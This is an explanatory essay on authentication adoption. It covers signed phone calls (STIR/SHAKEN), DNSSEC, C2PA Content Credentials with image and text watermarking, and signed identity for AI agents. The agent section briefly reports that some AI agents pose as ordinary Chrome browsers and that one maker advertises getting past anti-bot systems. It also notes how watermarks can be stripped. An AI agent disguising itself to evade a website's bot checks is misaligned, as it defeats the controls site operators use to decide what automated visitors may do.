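Caller ID has the same flaw as the From line of an email. The caller's side supplies the number and the network passes it on, so Mallory can make Alice's phone display the number of Alice's bank. The phone industry's answer, set up in 2018, is STIR/SHAKEN, in which phone companies sign the calls they handle. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, describes the process in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a package of proposed rules:

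1. The bank places a call. Its phone company considers what it knows about the bank and the number.
2. The company's software writes a short record containing the calling number, the company's name and a grade for how well it knows the caller, and signs the record with the company's private key.
3. The record travels with the message that sets up the call, along with the location of the company's public key.
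4. Alice's phone company fetches the key, tests the signature and can use the result when it decides whether to block the call or label it as spam.

The signer is the phone company, so the signature shows which company is vouching for the call. The grade, or attestation level, shows how much it is vouching for:

- **A (full):** the company put the call on the network, knows the customer and has verified that the customer may use the number.
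- **B (partial):** the company put the call on the network and knows the customer, but hasn't verified the number.
- **C (gateway):** the company has no relationship with the caller, as when a call arrives from abroad, or can't meet the conditions for A or B.

A phone company asserts that the number is genuine only when it gives a call an A attestation, and many honest calls get a B or a C. To get a certificate, a phone company needs approval under the policies of the industry-run Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA).

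### A deadline with exceptions

The FCC had proposed to make STIR/SHAKEN compulsory if the major carriers didn't adopt it voluntarily by the end of 2019. That December Congress passed the TRACED Act, which made adoption compulsory. The FCC (2020) then ordered every company that originates or delivers calls to implement STIR/SHAKEN by 30 June 2021, but only on the parts of its network that use internet technology. The Act let the FCC extend the deadline for companies facing undue hardship. The agency reviews these extensions every year, most recently in *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025).

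| Who got more time | Until |
|---|---|
| Small providers (up to 100,000 lines) with their own networks | June 2023 |
| Small providers without their own networks | June 2022 |
| Services about to close | June 2022 |
| Providers that can't get signing credentials | Open-ended |
| Small providers of satellite calls | Open-ended |
| Any part of a network without internet technology | Until a workable alternative exists |

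Most of these exceptions are now minor. Only nine companies claimed the satellite extension in 2026. Another 338 claimed the extension for companies that can't get credentials, but 272 of them gave a reason that belongs under a different exemption. The FCC has proposed ending the credentials extension. The exception for older networks has mattered far more, because it affects even companies that sign all their calls.

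### Signatures that never arrive

The signature travels in a part of the call's set-up message that older phone equipment can't carry. Suppose the bank's company signs a call and passes it to a long-distance carrier, which hands it to a third company whose old switches drop the signature. Alice's company then receives an unsigned call even if its own network is modern. In a hypothetical network where each handover preserves the signature 90% of the time, only about 66% of signatures would survive four handovers. A photograph can similarly lose its provenance record when a website strips the file's metadata.

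TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, has measured the share of calls arriving with a signature each month since April 2021, using calls that hundreds of its customers receive from other phone companies. By its count, which the FCC quotes, that share fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025. It was 42.7% the following March, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026). TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that it then jumped to 54.3% in July and reached a record 54.8% in August.

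No logistic curve fits that path, and the number of signers does not explain the fall. More than 550 companies gained the right to sign during 2025, bringing the total above 1,900, according to the governance authority's annual report, STI-GA (2026). TransNexus thinks the low figures reflect calls passing through old equipment. It gives no reason for the summer's jump. Its sample consists of its own customers, so one or two large companies changing routes might be enough to move the figures.

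TNS (2026), which supplies call-screening data to carriers, found that 85% of the traffic among seven of the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of the traffic among smaller carriers. Smalley, in *AI robocall scams rise as small carriers lag on anti-spoofing rules*, reports that TNS attributes the difference to cost and old infrastructure. Smalley describes most of the smaller companies as failing to comply with the TRACED Act, but a company with old switches can legally leave its calls unsigned.

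The exception gives such companies little reason to hurry. The FCC has also acknowledged that its rules on what carriers pay each other may encourage them to keep old equipment. Trade groups claim that some scam calls are deliberately routed over old networks to remove the signature that would identify the company responsible. In May 2026 the FCC proposed banning this practice and requiring carriers to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over internet connections. It is also considering a separate signing method for old networks, the subject of an earlier proposal also titled *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025).

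### Signed calls that nobody wanted

Many signed calls are the kind the law was supposed to stop. Numeracle, a company that vets callers, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, shops and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Some of those Bs may have been correct, since a B doesn't vouch for the number. TNS has clearer evidence from calls that displayed invalid numbers, where an A must be wrong. In the first half of 2025, some of the top carriers gave an A to about 8% of such calls, and smaller carriers gave one to 57%.

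Attestation levels still give some indication of which calls are robocalls. In TransNexus's August figures, 1.6% of calls signed with an A were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of those signed with a C. But A calls are so much more common that they made up about 39% of the signed robocalls whose level can be worked out from those figures. In July, the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 98.6% of the calls they signed, according to TransNexus's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026). The figure fell to 71% in August.

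The best-known false A grade went to 3,978 calls that used a deepfake of Joe Biden's voice and a spoofed number. Lingo Telecom gave the grade because its customer had assured it that the number was legitimate.

The TRACED Act required phone companies to sign calls but gave them little reason to sign honestly. They earn money from the calls they carry, and an A makes a call look more trustworthy to the company that receives it. A company that vouches falsely risks losing its right to sign, but that rarely happens, and STI-GA reports no revocations for false attestation in 2025. That year, 99 companies lost the right because they hadn't paid their fees, another 99 because they hadn't supplied the data used to calculate them, and seven more faced revocation after the FCC had deleted their entries from its register of phone companies. The problem looks concentrated enough to police, since the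 call-tracing company ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed.

People who answer the phone can't police calls themselves. STIR/SHAKEN can help them spot a spoofed number but doesn't tell them who is calling, as the FCC concedes in *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025). Under that proposal, a phone company that shows customers that a call has an A-level attestation would also have to show the caller's verified name. Showing the name may not change much, since Chrome's users took no notice when the company name beside the web address disappeared.

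The law most clearly helps investigators, who can trace illegal calls faster because each signature names the company that vouched for the call. The FCC now wants to use that information against those companies by requiring carriers to vet whoever sends them calls and to cut off offenders. In September 2026, 49 attorneys general urged it to go ahead. Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the FCC also voted in November to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to US phone numbers.

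### DNSSEC: signatures for the internet's directory

DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the records in DNS, the internet's directory of names. The domain's software signs each set of records with a private key and publishes the public key next to them. The domain's owner also sends a fingerprint of that key to the registry, the organisation that runs the domain ending. The registry signs and publishes the fingerprint, which links the domain to the chain of keys that starts at the directory's root. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users and mostly belong to internet providers, can check these signatures. If a signature fails, a resolver that checks returns an error instead of an address.

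The IETF published the current version of DNSSEC in 2005, and since 2010 the root has had a signing key that all resolvers can trust. Top-level domains, such as .com and .nl, then adopted DNSSEC quickly. By July 2021, 1,372 of 1,498 were part of the chain of trust that starts at the root, according to the *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022). ICANN, which coordinates the domain-name system, requires new generic top-level domains to be signed. The 126 that weren't part of the chain were all country-code domains, which are exempt from that requirement.

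Nobody has similar power over the millions of names below. APNIC Blog's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts the share of domains with a complete chain at 7% in 2025. *Mind the Gap* (2025) counts 203,395 domains with a fingerprint at the registry among 3.9 million ranked domains, or 5.2%, which implies a slightly lower share among popular sites. About 65,000 more had published a key but no fingerprint, so a resolver could not connect their signatures to the chain.

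DNSSEC checking is much further along than signing, the reverse of what happened with software packages. APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, found that 36% of users had resolvers that checked DNSSEC signatures in 2025. Huston (2025) explains in *Some DNSSEC Measurements* that this figure counts users, not resolvers or signed names. It can therefore rise quickly when one internet provider switches on checking for millions of customers. The Dutch registry SIDN reports in *Half of all Dutch internet users now have DNSSEC-validating resolvers* that the worldwide share once doubled in two years, mostly because of a few large Asian providers.

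A lookup is protected only if the domain is signed and the user's resolver checks the signature. If the two were independent, a signing rate of 7% and a checking rate of 36% would protect about 2.5% of lookups. Data from Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver, suggest the real figure is lower. In the third quarter of 2026, 9.9% of queries were for signed domains, but only 0.57% were validated end to end, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026).

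### Why owners leave it off

A mistake with DNSSEC can take a domain offline. If an owner replaces a key without updating the fingerprint, every resolver that checks signatures will treat the genuine site as a forgery. The survey *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020) cites a study in which such resolvers couldn't reach about 74% of misconfigured domains. In September 2021 the messaging company Slack hit a problem while turning DNSSEC on and tried to undo the change. Resolvers had stored its fingerprint and kept expecting signatures, so some customers couldn't reach Slack for up to a day. Owners face this risk alone, and it grows as more resolvers check signatures.

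APNIC Blog argues that better tools have made such accidents less likely, but CircleID suggests that keeping DNSSEC running is still harder than it should be. Part of the difficulty is that the domain's owner, the company that hosts its DNS records, the company that sold the name and the registry may all have to act.

Browsers don't show whether a domain uses DNSSEC, and a site that adopts it gains no visitors. HTTPS also protects against much of the same danger. If Mallory forges a DNS answer and sends Alice to a fake bank.example, she still can't present a valid certificate for that name, so Alice's browser will warn her. DNSSEC remains useful alongside HTTPS because certificate authorities use DNS to check who controls a domain, and an attacker who can forge the answers they receive may obtain a genuine certificate.

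Orders haven't always worked either. *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW* (2020) examined the websites of US emergency-alert agencies and found DNSSEC on fewer than 10% of their .gov names, though it describes DNSSEC as mandatory there. The 2017 order on federal email came with monthly progress reports and scans, which may be why agencies took it more seriously.

### Paying for signatures

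Financial incentives have worked better. The registries for Sweden (.se) and the Netherlands (.nl) gave registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public, a discount on signed names. Around half of the names under both endings were eventually signed, while an early study found DNSSEC on only 0.6% of .com domains.

The discounts were too small for most owners to notice, but they added up for large registrars. If a registry takes 30 cents a year off each signed name, a registrar with 500,000 names can save $150,000 a year by automating the work once and signing them all. Registrars that also run their customers' DNS can do this without customers having to learn what DNSSEC is, much as hosting companies did with HTTPS. The discounts probably weren't the only reason signing spread, since both registries also promoted DNSSEC and helped registrars adopt it. Signing protected a Swedish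 or Dutch site's visitors only if their own internet providers checked the signatures.

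## Content Credentials and watermarks

Content Credentials are signed provenance records stored in a media file. Several of the largest AI companies now add them, a watermark, or both to what their tools make. But as with signed phone calls, much of the proof never reaches the people it is meant for. In March 2026 a journalist posted AI images and videos on five social platforms that had promised to label them. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled two-thirds, while Instagram labelled one image in seven.

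### What a record contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a nonprofit standards body, publishes the standard. Suppose Mallory asks an AI image service for a picture of the head office of bank.example on fire. If the service supports Content Credentials, its software does four things before she downloads the file:

1. It writes assertions, which are short statements about the file. Here they record that the picture is new, that a generative AI model made it, and which tool and time were involved.
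2. It condenses the picture's data into a hash, the kind of short fingerprint that every digital signature relies on, and adds it to the assertions. Changing one pixel changes the hash, so nobody can move the record to another picture unnoticed.
3. It lists all of this in a summary, called the claim, and signs the claim with the company's private key.
4. It adds the company's certificate, usually with a timestamp from an independent service, and embeds the record in the file.

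If Mallory then crops the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor keeps the first record and adds a second with its own hash and signature. A reader can follow the records back to the AI service.

To check a file, software recomputes the hash, tests the signature and looks for the signer on C2PA's trust list. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), "valid" means that the record is intact, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on the list. Anyone can run the signing software, so Mallory could sign her picture with a home-made certificate and assert that a camera took it, and the record would still be valid.

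A trusted record can mislead too. A camera that signs its photographs can't distinguish a burning building from a picture of one on a screen, and its software may have flaws. In August 2025 Nikon introduced signing on its Z6III camera. Within weeks a user, Adam Horshack, showed that the multiple-exposure mode would merge a picture from another camera into a new shot and sign the result as the Z6III's own. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, including those used to sign genuine photographs. As in the TanStack attack on npm, the software let people sign things they shouldn't have been able to, without a stolen key.

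### Marks that survive a screenshot

Mallory can remove the record without any skill. A screenshot of the picture is a new file without the record, and many websites discard the record when they compress an upload.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. In a simple version, the image service keeps a secret pattern that assigns a plus or minus sign to each pixel. It makes each plus pixel one step brighter and each minus pixel one step darker on a 256-step scale, a change too small to see. The detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by its sign and averages the results. In an unmarked picture of a million pixels, the pluses and minuses nearly cancel, and if brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the average will usually be within about 0.05 of zero. In a marked picture, it will be about 1.

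Cropping or resizing ruins this simple scheme, because the pixels no longer line up with the pattern. Google's SynthID and similar systems instead use one neural network trained to hide a mark and another trained to find it after such changes.

Text has no pixels, so a text generator can hide a mark in its choice of words. In one well-known method, a secret key sorts the possible next words into two equal halves, with a different split at each position, and the generator leans towards the first half. A detector with the key counts how many of the $n$ words, $g$, come from the first half and computes

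$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

which is how far the count lies from chance, in standard deviations. If 140 of 200 words come from the first half, $z$ is about 5.7, and chance is practically ruled out. With the same proportion in a 20-word message, $z$ is only 1.8, and about 6% of unmarked messages would score as high. Text watermarks are therefore weak on short posts, and paraphrasing wears them away.

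The third technique does not change the file. The service computes a fingerprint from how the picture looks. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint barely changes when someone compresses or shrinks the file. The service stores it in a database, where a checker can later search for the closest match. Matching is probabilistic, so errors grow with the size of the database. If two unrelated pictures match once in 100 million comparisons, a search through a billion pictures will return about ten false matches.

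C2PA calls the combination of signed record, watermark and fingerprint "durable" Content Credentials. The service stores a copy of the signed record with the picture's fingerprint, and marks the picture with a hidden watermark that points to the record. If someone finds Mallory's screenshot, a checker can use the watermark to fetch the original record, or use the fingerprint if the watermark is gone. But someone has to run the database for as long as the pictures circulate, and checkers need access to it. C2PA also warns that attackers can remove or forge watermarks. A forged watermark could make a genuine photograph look AI-generated.

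### Seven years of announcements

Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative in November 2019 with the New York Times and Twitter. In February 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other companies founded C2PA to write the technical standard, and its first full version came out in January 2022. That October Adobe presented Leica and Nikon cameras that could sign photos. Leica put the first camera with this feature on sale a year later.

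AI companies and social platforms followed in 2024. OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to its images that February, and by the end of the year TikTok, LinkedIn, Meta and YouTube were all using hidden marks to apply at least some of their labels. In 2025 Google released the Pixel 10, a phone whose camera signs every photo by default.

C2PA also set up a conformance programme, which tests products and decides which certificates belong on its trust list. C2PA's deployment guidance, written for buyers without technical knowledge, dates the launch to 4 June 2025, but C2PA (2026), which announces version 2.3 of the standard, puts it in late 2025. Version 2.3, from early 2026, added support for live video and plain text documents. By July the standard had reached version 2.4 and C2PA had published the deployment guidance. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee that month, according to The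 News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

The figures that promoters quote mostly measure interest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports more than 6,000 members, but members don't have to sign anything. Meta had a seat on C2PA's steering committee while its AI tool did not attach Content Credentials. Conformance tests give a stricter measure of adoption. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed them, over 120 more companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Products can use the standard without taking the tests, so 54 is a minimum for the number that sign or check Content Credentials.

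Neither organisation reports what share of the pictures people see carry a valid record, which would be the figure comparable with the HTTPS share in Chrome. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, from a company that makes online ads, says that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. Coverage is hard to judge from this count without the total amount of AI content on TikTok. Platforms also apply labels when creators declare AI use or a classifier suspects it, so a label doesn't always mean that the content carries a valid record.

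The spread of signing to ordinary photography will depend on phones. gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026) lists Apple among the companies now engaging with the effort, and Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced in October 2026 that the British government is trialling the records on some of its own material. Most genuine photographs still have no record, yet C2PA's guidance tells readers to be cautious about content that lacks one. As with honest mail that arrives unsigned, following that advice today would cast doubt on nearly every photograph on the web.

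### What platforms do with the marks

In an independent test in October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a Content Credentials record to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube added a warning, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it. All eight platforms removed the record, so viewers could not use it to check where the video came from.

That was a single video. In the same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that it had posted AI images and videos 516 times on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app generator.

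For a second audit, published in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI:

| Platform | Share of test items labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved in five months, and Google was attaching C2PA records more consistently. The results also depended on which device uploaded the file.

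The audits probably overstate how well the system works. All the test items came from companies that had promised to mark their output, and nobody tried to remove the marks. A fraudster would use a tool that adds no marks. But the test items weren't a random sample of what people post, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how platforms treat ordinary AI content.

Much of the shortfall came from companies using marks that others didn't look for. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every item from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, so the best platforms could already read a well-marked file every time. Meta's tool used a different mark designed by IPTC, an unsigned note in the file's ordinary metadata. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

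People in the industry disagree about why this persists. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read the records for internal purposes without showing them to users, and that he expected more to do so. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, thinks platforms have the engineers to fix it immediately but lack the will. The results for OpenAI's images favour Quinn's view. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, asked companies facing real technical obstacles to name them. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok said only that labelling was a work in progress.

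Most large platforms read a file's provenance record, apply their own label and then strip the record from the file, according to the marketing site Make Influence. The site cites a June 2026 analysis by the think tank RAND, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, which argues that the standard works only if every step from camera to screen follows it. A viewer on LinkedIn sees a label, but someone who downloads the image and posts it elsewhere shares a file without the record. Viewers may also ignore the label, just as Chrome's users ignored company names in the address bar.

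Other critics object to the standard itself. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a summary of a longer security study, calls C2PA a promising idea but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, because it could mislead people who trust it too early.

Some AI companies also offer detectors that check a picture for the company's own watermark. EBU Spotlight (2026) reports that Meta and TikTok introduced theirs in the summer of 2026. In August, Indicator could find detectors for only six of thirteen companies that make AI images, video or sound. It ran 243 tests and reports that only one detector caught every image from its own company's generator.

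Asking a chatbot isn't a substitute for checking a video's watermarks and credentials. OpenAI's video generator Sora put a visible mark, an invisible one and a C2PA record on its videos. The Decoder reports that in a test by the fact-checking company NewsGuard, ChatGPT, which OpenAI also makes, failed to recognise 92% of Sora videos without the visible mark and 7.5% of those with it. ChatGPT evidently relied on the visible mark.

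### Which generators mark their output

Google's watermark is becoming a shared one. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as Google's partners in this work, but that doesn't show that each company already marks everything it makes.

| Company | Marks in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google | C2PA records and SynthID watermarks |
| OpenAI | C2PA records on images; SynthID partner |
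| Adobe | C2PA records on images from its Firefly generator |
| Meta | Unsigned IPTC metadata; no C2PA records in Indicator's March audit |
| ElevenLabs (synthetic voices) | SynthID partner |
| Anthropic | Watermarks in Claude's text, announced in August |

Google began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in May 2024, more than two years before Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude's text. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic described its method as the European rules took effect, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

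Masnick (2026), the founder of the technology site Techdirt, objects to the text mark for a different reason. The mark shows only that someone used AI, so it doesn't distinguish a person polishing a letter in their second language from a spammer. He also relays a warning about Content Credentials from WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports transparency rules. In its example, a filmmaker gives her name and email address when she installs editing software that signs its output. She later sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the record in the file could identify her. The standard doesn't require a person's name, but people may not know what their software adds.

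### Who the law binds

Labelling laws now apply in several of the largest markets. South Korea and Vietnam also have such rules. They put duties on different parties:

| Law | AI generators | Platforms | Device makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Machine-readable marks and a means of detection, from 2 August 2026; older systems from 2 December 2026 | None as hosts | None |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Hidden marks in images, video and audio, and a free detector, from 2 August 2026, for services with over a million monthly users | Large platforms must read and show provenance data and not strip it, from 1 January 2027 | Cameras and phones first produced from 2028 must offer signing |
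| China's labelling measures | Visible labels and hidden metadata, from 1 September 2025 | Must check uploads for the metadata and label them | None |
| India's 2026 IT rules | Labels and embedded metadata, from 20 February 2026 | Large platforms must ask uploaders about AI use, check the answers and label | None |

The California entries reflect the amendment signed in October 2025, which moved the start date from January to August 2026 and added the duties on platforms and device makers. Of the four, only California covers every stage from camera to feed.

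Under China's rules, platforms must label AI content even when the proof is missing. They label a file as made by AI if it has the hidden metadata, as possibly made by AI if it has no metadata but the uploader declares AI use, and as suspected AI content if the platform only detects signs of AI. This lets platforms act on weak evidence without blocking anything, though it doesn't remove Bob's problem.

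In Europe, the duty to mark falls on providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, deployers, the organisations that use the system, have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. People acting privately are exempt. A social platform that only hosts someone else's picture is neither a provider nor a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require it to read or keep the marks.

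Under the original timetable, the requirement would have applied to every generator on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market four more months. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that this period ended on 2 December, and violations can now cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The deadline is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. At the time of Indicator's August test, most of the seven companies without a detector probably still had time to comply with European law, so any breach was more likely of California's.

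In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. According to IPTC (2026), companies that sign the code will attach both signed, timestamped metadata and an invisible watermark. They will also leave existing marks in place when a user feeds a marked file into their system, and give the public a free way to detect their output. IPTC says C2PA is the only current technology that fits the code's description of the metadata, but thinks no technology yet meets the Act's own requirement that marks be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.

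Interoperability is the most practical of these problems. A fact-checker with a suspicious picture currently has to upload it to each company's detector in turn. If thirteen detectors each wrongly and independently flagged 1% of genuine photographs, about 12% of them would set off at least one detector. The code therefore requires signatories to connect their detectors by 2 February 2027, either through a common way to route queries or with a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

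The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the part for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, xAI, Suno and ElevenLabs aren't on the list, and neither is Adobe, which started the Content Authenticity Initiative. These companies must still obey the Act, but they can show compliance in another way.

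### Models that anyone can download

These laws work best on companies that run the AI themselves, because they can mark a file before the user gets it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The model itself usually produces unmarked output, and the publisher's accompanying code adds any watermark as a separate step, as it did for the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. A user can delete that step in a minute.

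A publisher could instead train the mark into the model, so that its pictures or text carry a detectable signal without any extra step. The first draft of the European code suggested this, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). By the second draft the measure was at risk of being dropped, and WITNESS (2026) urged the drafters to keep it. WITNESS argued that without it, private use of open weights "carries no obligation at any point in the chain". Article 50 covers neither the publisher of a bare model nor the private user, so the law may not require anyone to mark the result.

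IPTC's summary of the final code lists signed metadata, watermarks and optional fingerprinting or logging, with no mention of marks trained into weights. The Commission's guidelines only encourage model makers to build in marking. California has gone further. From January 2027, sites that distribute models may not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't add the hidden marks. That should make marking code more common in new releases, but anyone with the files can still remove it, and copies of older models are already on people's computers.

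## Identity for AI agents

A website can check an AI agent each time it requests a page and refuse the request, whereas an AI-generated picture can circulate for years without anyone checking where it came from. But few agents offer reliable proof of identity. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that only one of the 30 deployed agents it documents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

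Suppose Alice tells an assistant run by assistant.example to buy her a train ticket at rail.example. The railway may want to know three things:

- which company operates the agent;
- which person it is acting for;
- what that person has allowed it to do, such as spending up to €50.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, covers only the operator. OAuth, an older standard for granting access to accounts, covers the person and the permissions wherever that person has an account. Payment networks are building their own schemes for agents that spend money.

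### Names, addresses and signatures

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by the user-agent string, a name that a program sends with each request. Any program can send any name. Google told the engineers working on Web Bot Auth that changing the name in an ordinary copy of Chrome takes less than a minute. Careful websites also compare the visitor's internet address with a list that the bot's operator publishes. This works for a large crawler with its own addresses, but many agents run on rented cloud machines, whose addresses belong to the cloud company. Others run on the user's computer and share the user's home internet address.

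Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a signature instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, and Major works at Google. In Alice's case, their method works like this:

1. The assistant's operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on assistant.example.
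2. When the agent requests a page from rail.example, its software adds three headers, which are lines of text that accompany a web request. One names assistant.example. Another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the key that made it and the time it expires. The third contains the signature.
3. The railway's server, or a network company in front of it, fetches the directory from assistant.example unless it has a recent copy.
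4. It finds the right key, tests the signature and checks that it hasn't expired.
5. The railway decides whether to admit, slow down or block the agent.

Email went through a similar change. A list of addresses works like SPF, and a signature with a published key works like DKIM. As with DKIM, a valid signature shows only that someone with a key from assistant.example signed the request, not that Alice sent the agent.

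Someone who captures a signature can also reuse it. The draft requires a signature to cover the website's name but not the particular page, so a minimal signature works on any page of rail.example until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison inspected a request from ChatGPT's agent and found that OpenAI had gone beyond the minimum, with a signature that covered the exact page and lasted one hour.

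The draft has no quick remedy for a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but websites will keep accepting it until their stored copies of the directory expire, which takes a day in the draft's example.

### What a missing signature means

The Web Bot Auth draft has no equivalent of DMARC's reject policy, so an operator can't announce that it signs all its requests. *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, from Google, says that Google signs only some of its agent's requests and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses.

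Bob's problem with unsigned email is also harder to solve here, because people's browsers don't sign their requests. Even if every honest agent signed, the railway couldn't refuse all unsigned visitors, since one of them might be Alice looking up a train herself. It would first have to work out which ones were machines. *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the charter of the IETF group writing the standard, leaves that problem out of scope.

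Detecting machines is also getting harder. Six of the 30 agents in the index present themselves as Chrome and connect from home or local addresses, and the maker of another, BrowserUse, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems. DataDome's *The Agentic Threats & Industry Trends Defining 2026 (So Far)* (2026) reports that Microsoft changed Playwright, a popular tool for controlling browsers with software, in June 2025. Since then, a browser that an AI agent controls through Playwright no longer declares itself automated. DataDome sells bot detection and benefits from concern about undetected bots, but anyone can test its claim about Playwright.

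### Deployment ahead of the standard

Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts to the IETF's web engineers in May 2025. That October, the IETF approved a working group and gave it until April 2026 to submit a finished method for approval, but the group missed the deadline. According to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the IETF adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, part of a service that tests websites for agents, lists a further revision from 29 October, still as a draft. The underlying method for signing web requests has been a published standard since February 2024.

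Some large companies didn't wait. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* confirms that the company signs requests from ChatGPT's cloud browser, and adds that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host websites, check those signatures automatically. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* confirms this for Cloudflare by listing the agent as verified and linking to its keys. The evidence for Amazon and Shopify comes from Lumar and from CHEQ, which sells bot protection.

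| Company | Role in Web Bot Auth, 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signs requests from ChatGPT's cloud browser | Its own page |
| Google | Signs some requests from Google-Agent, as an experiment | Its own page |
| Cloudflare | Checks signatures for websites on its network | Its own page |
| Akamai, HUMAN, Vercel | Check signatures for their customers | OpenAI's page |
| Amazon | Signs requests from a cloud browser it offers to developers | Third parties |
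| Shopify | Signs agents' requests and gives them higher rate limits | Third party |

Shopify's arrangement rewards signers directly, which C2PA has mostly not done. Signing lets an operator's agents load more pages, so the operator has a reason to sign even if most websites ignore the signature.

The companies don't yet all use the same format. The current draft requires a new layout for the header that names the operator. Google uses the new layout, while OpenAI's documentation shows the old one. In July, Singh (2026) reported in *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* that at least one major verifier accepted only the old layout, so an operator that followed the draft exactly could fail the check. Signatures can also get lost on the way, as they do in phone networks. OpenAI tells website owners whose checks fail to make sure intermediate servers aren't removing the headers.

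### Permission to act for Alice

A signature from assistant.example tells the railway nothing about Alice. The simplest way for an agent to act for her is to use a browser in which she has already logged in. The railway then can't tell the two apart, and the agent can do anything Alice could, including cancelling next week's trip. Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score*, call this workaround arguably unsafe and recommend OAuth, which many people have used to let one app into their account with another:

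1. The agent tries to open Alice's account at rail.example, and the site replies with the address of its authorisation server, the program that grants access.
2. The agent sends Alice to that server with a list of the permissions it wants, such as viewing timetables and buying tickets.
3. Alice logs in there and approves or refuses. The agent never sees her password.
4. The server gives the agent an access token, a string of characters that stands for those permissions and usually expires.
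5. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the railway checks it before doing anything.

OAuth lets a user cancel an access token without changing her password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI models to outside tools and data, uses OAuth but makes it optional, so server operators can accept connections without authorization.

A token from rail.example doesn't work at a shop where Alice has no account. It also may not show what happened if the assistant passed part of the job to a second agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens, one identifying Alice, one identifying the agent, and one recording that Alice has authorised this agent to do certain things for a certain time. A website could check all three and keep them as evidence in case of a dispute. The design extends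 OAuth and a related login standard, so websites could reuse much of what they already run.

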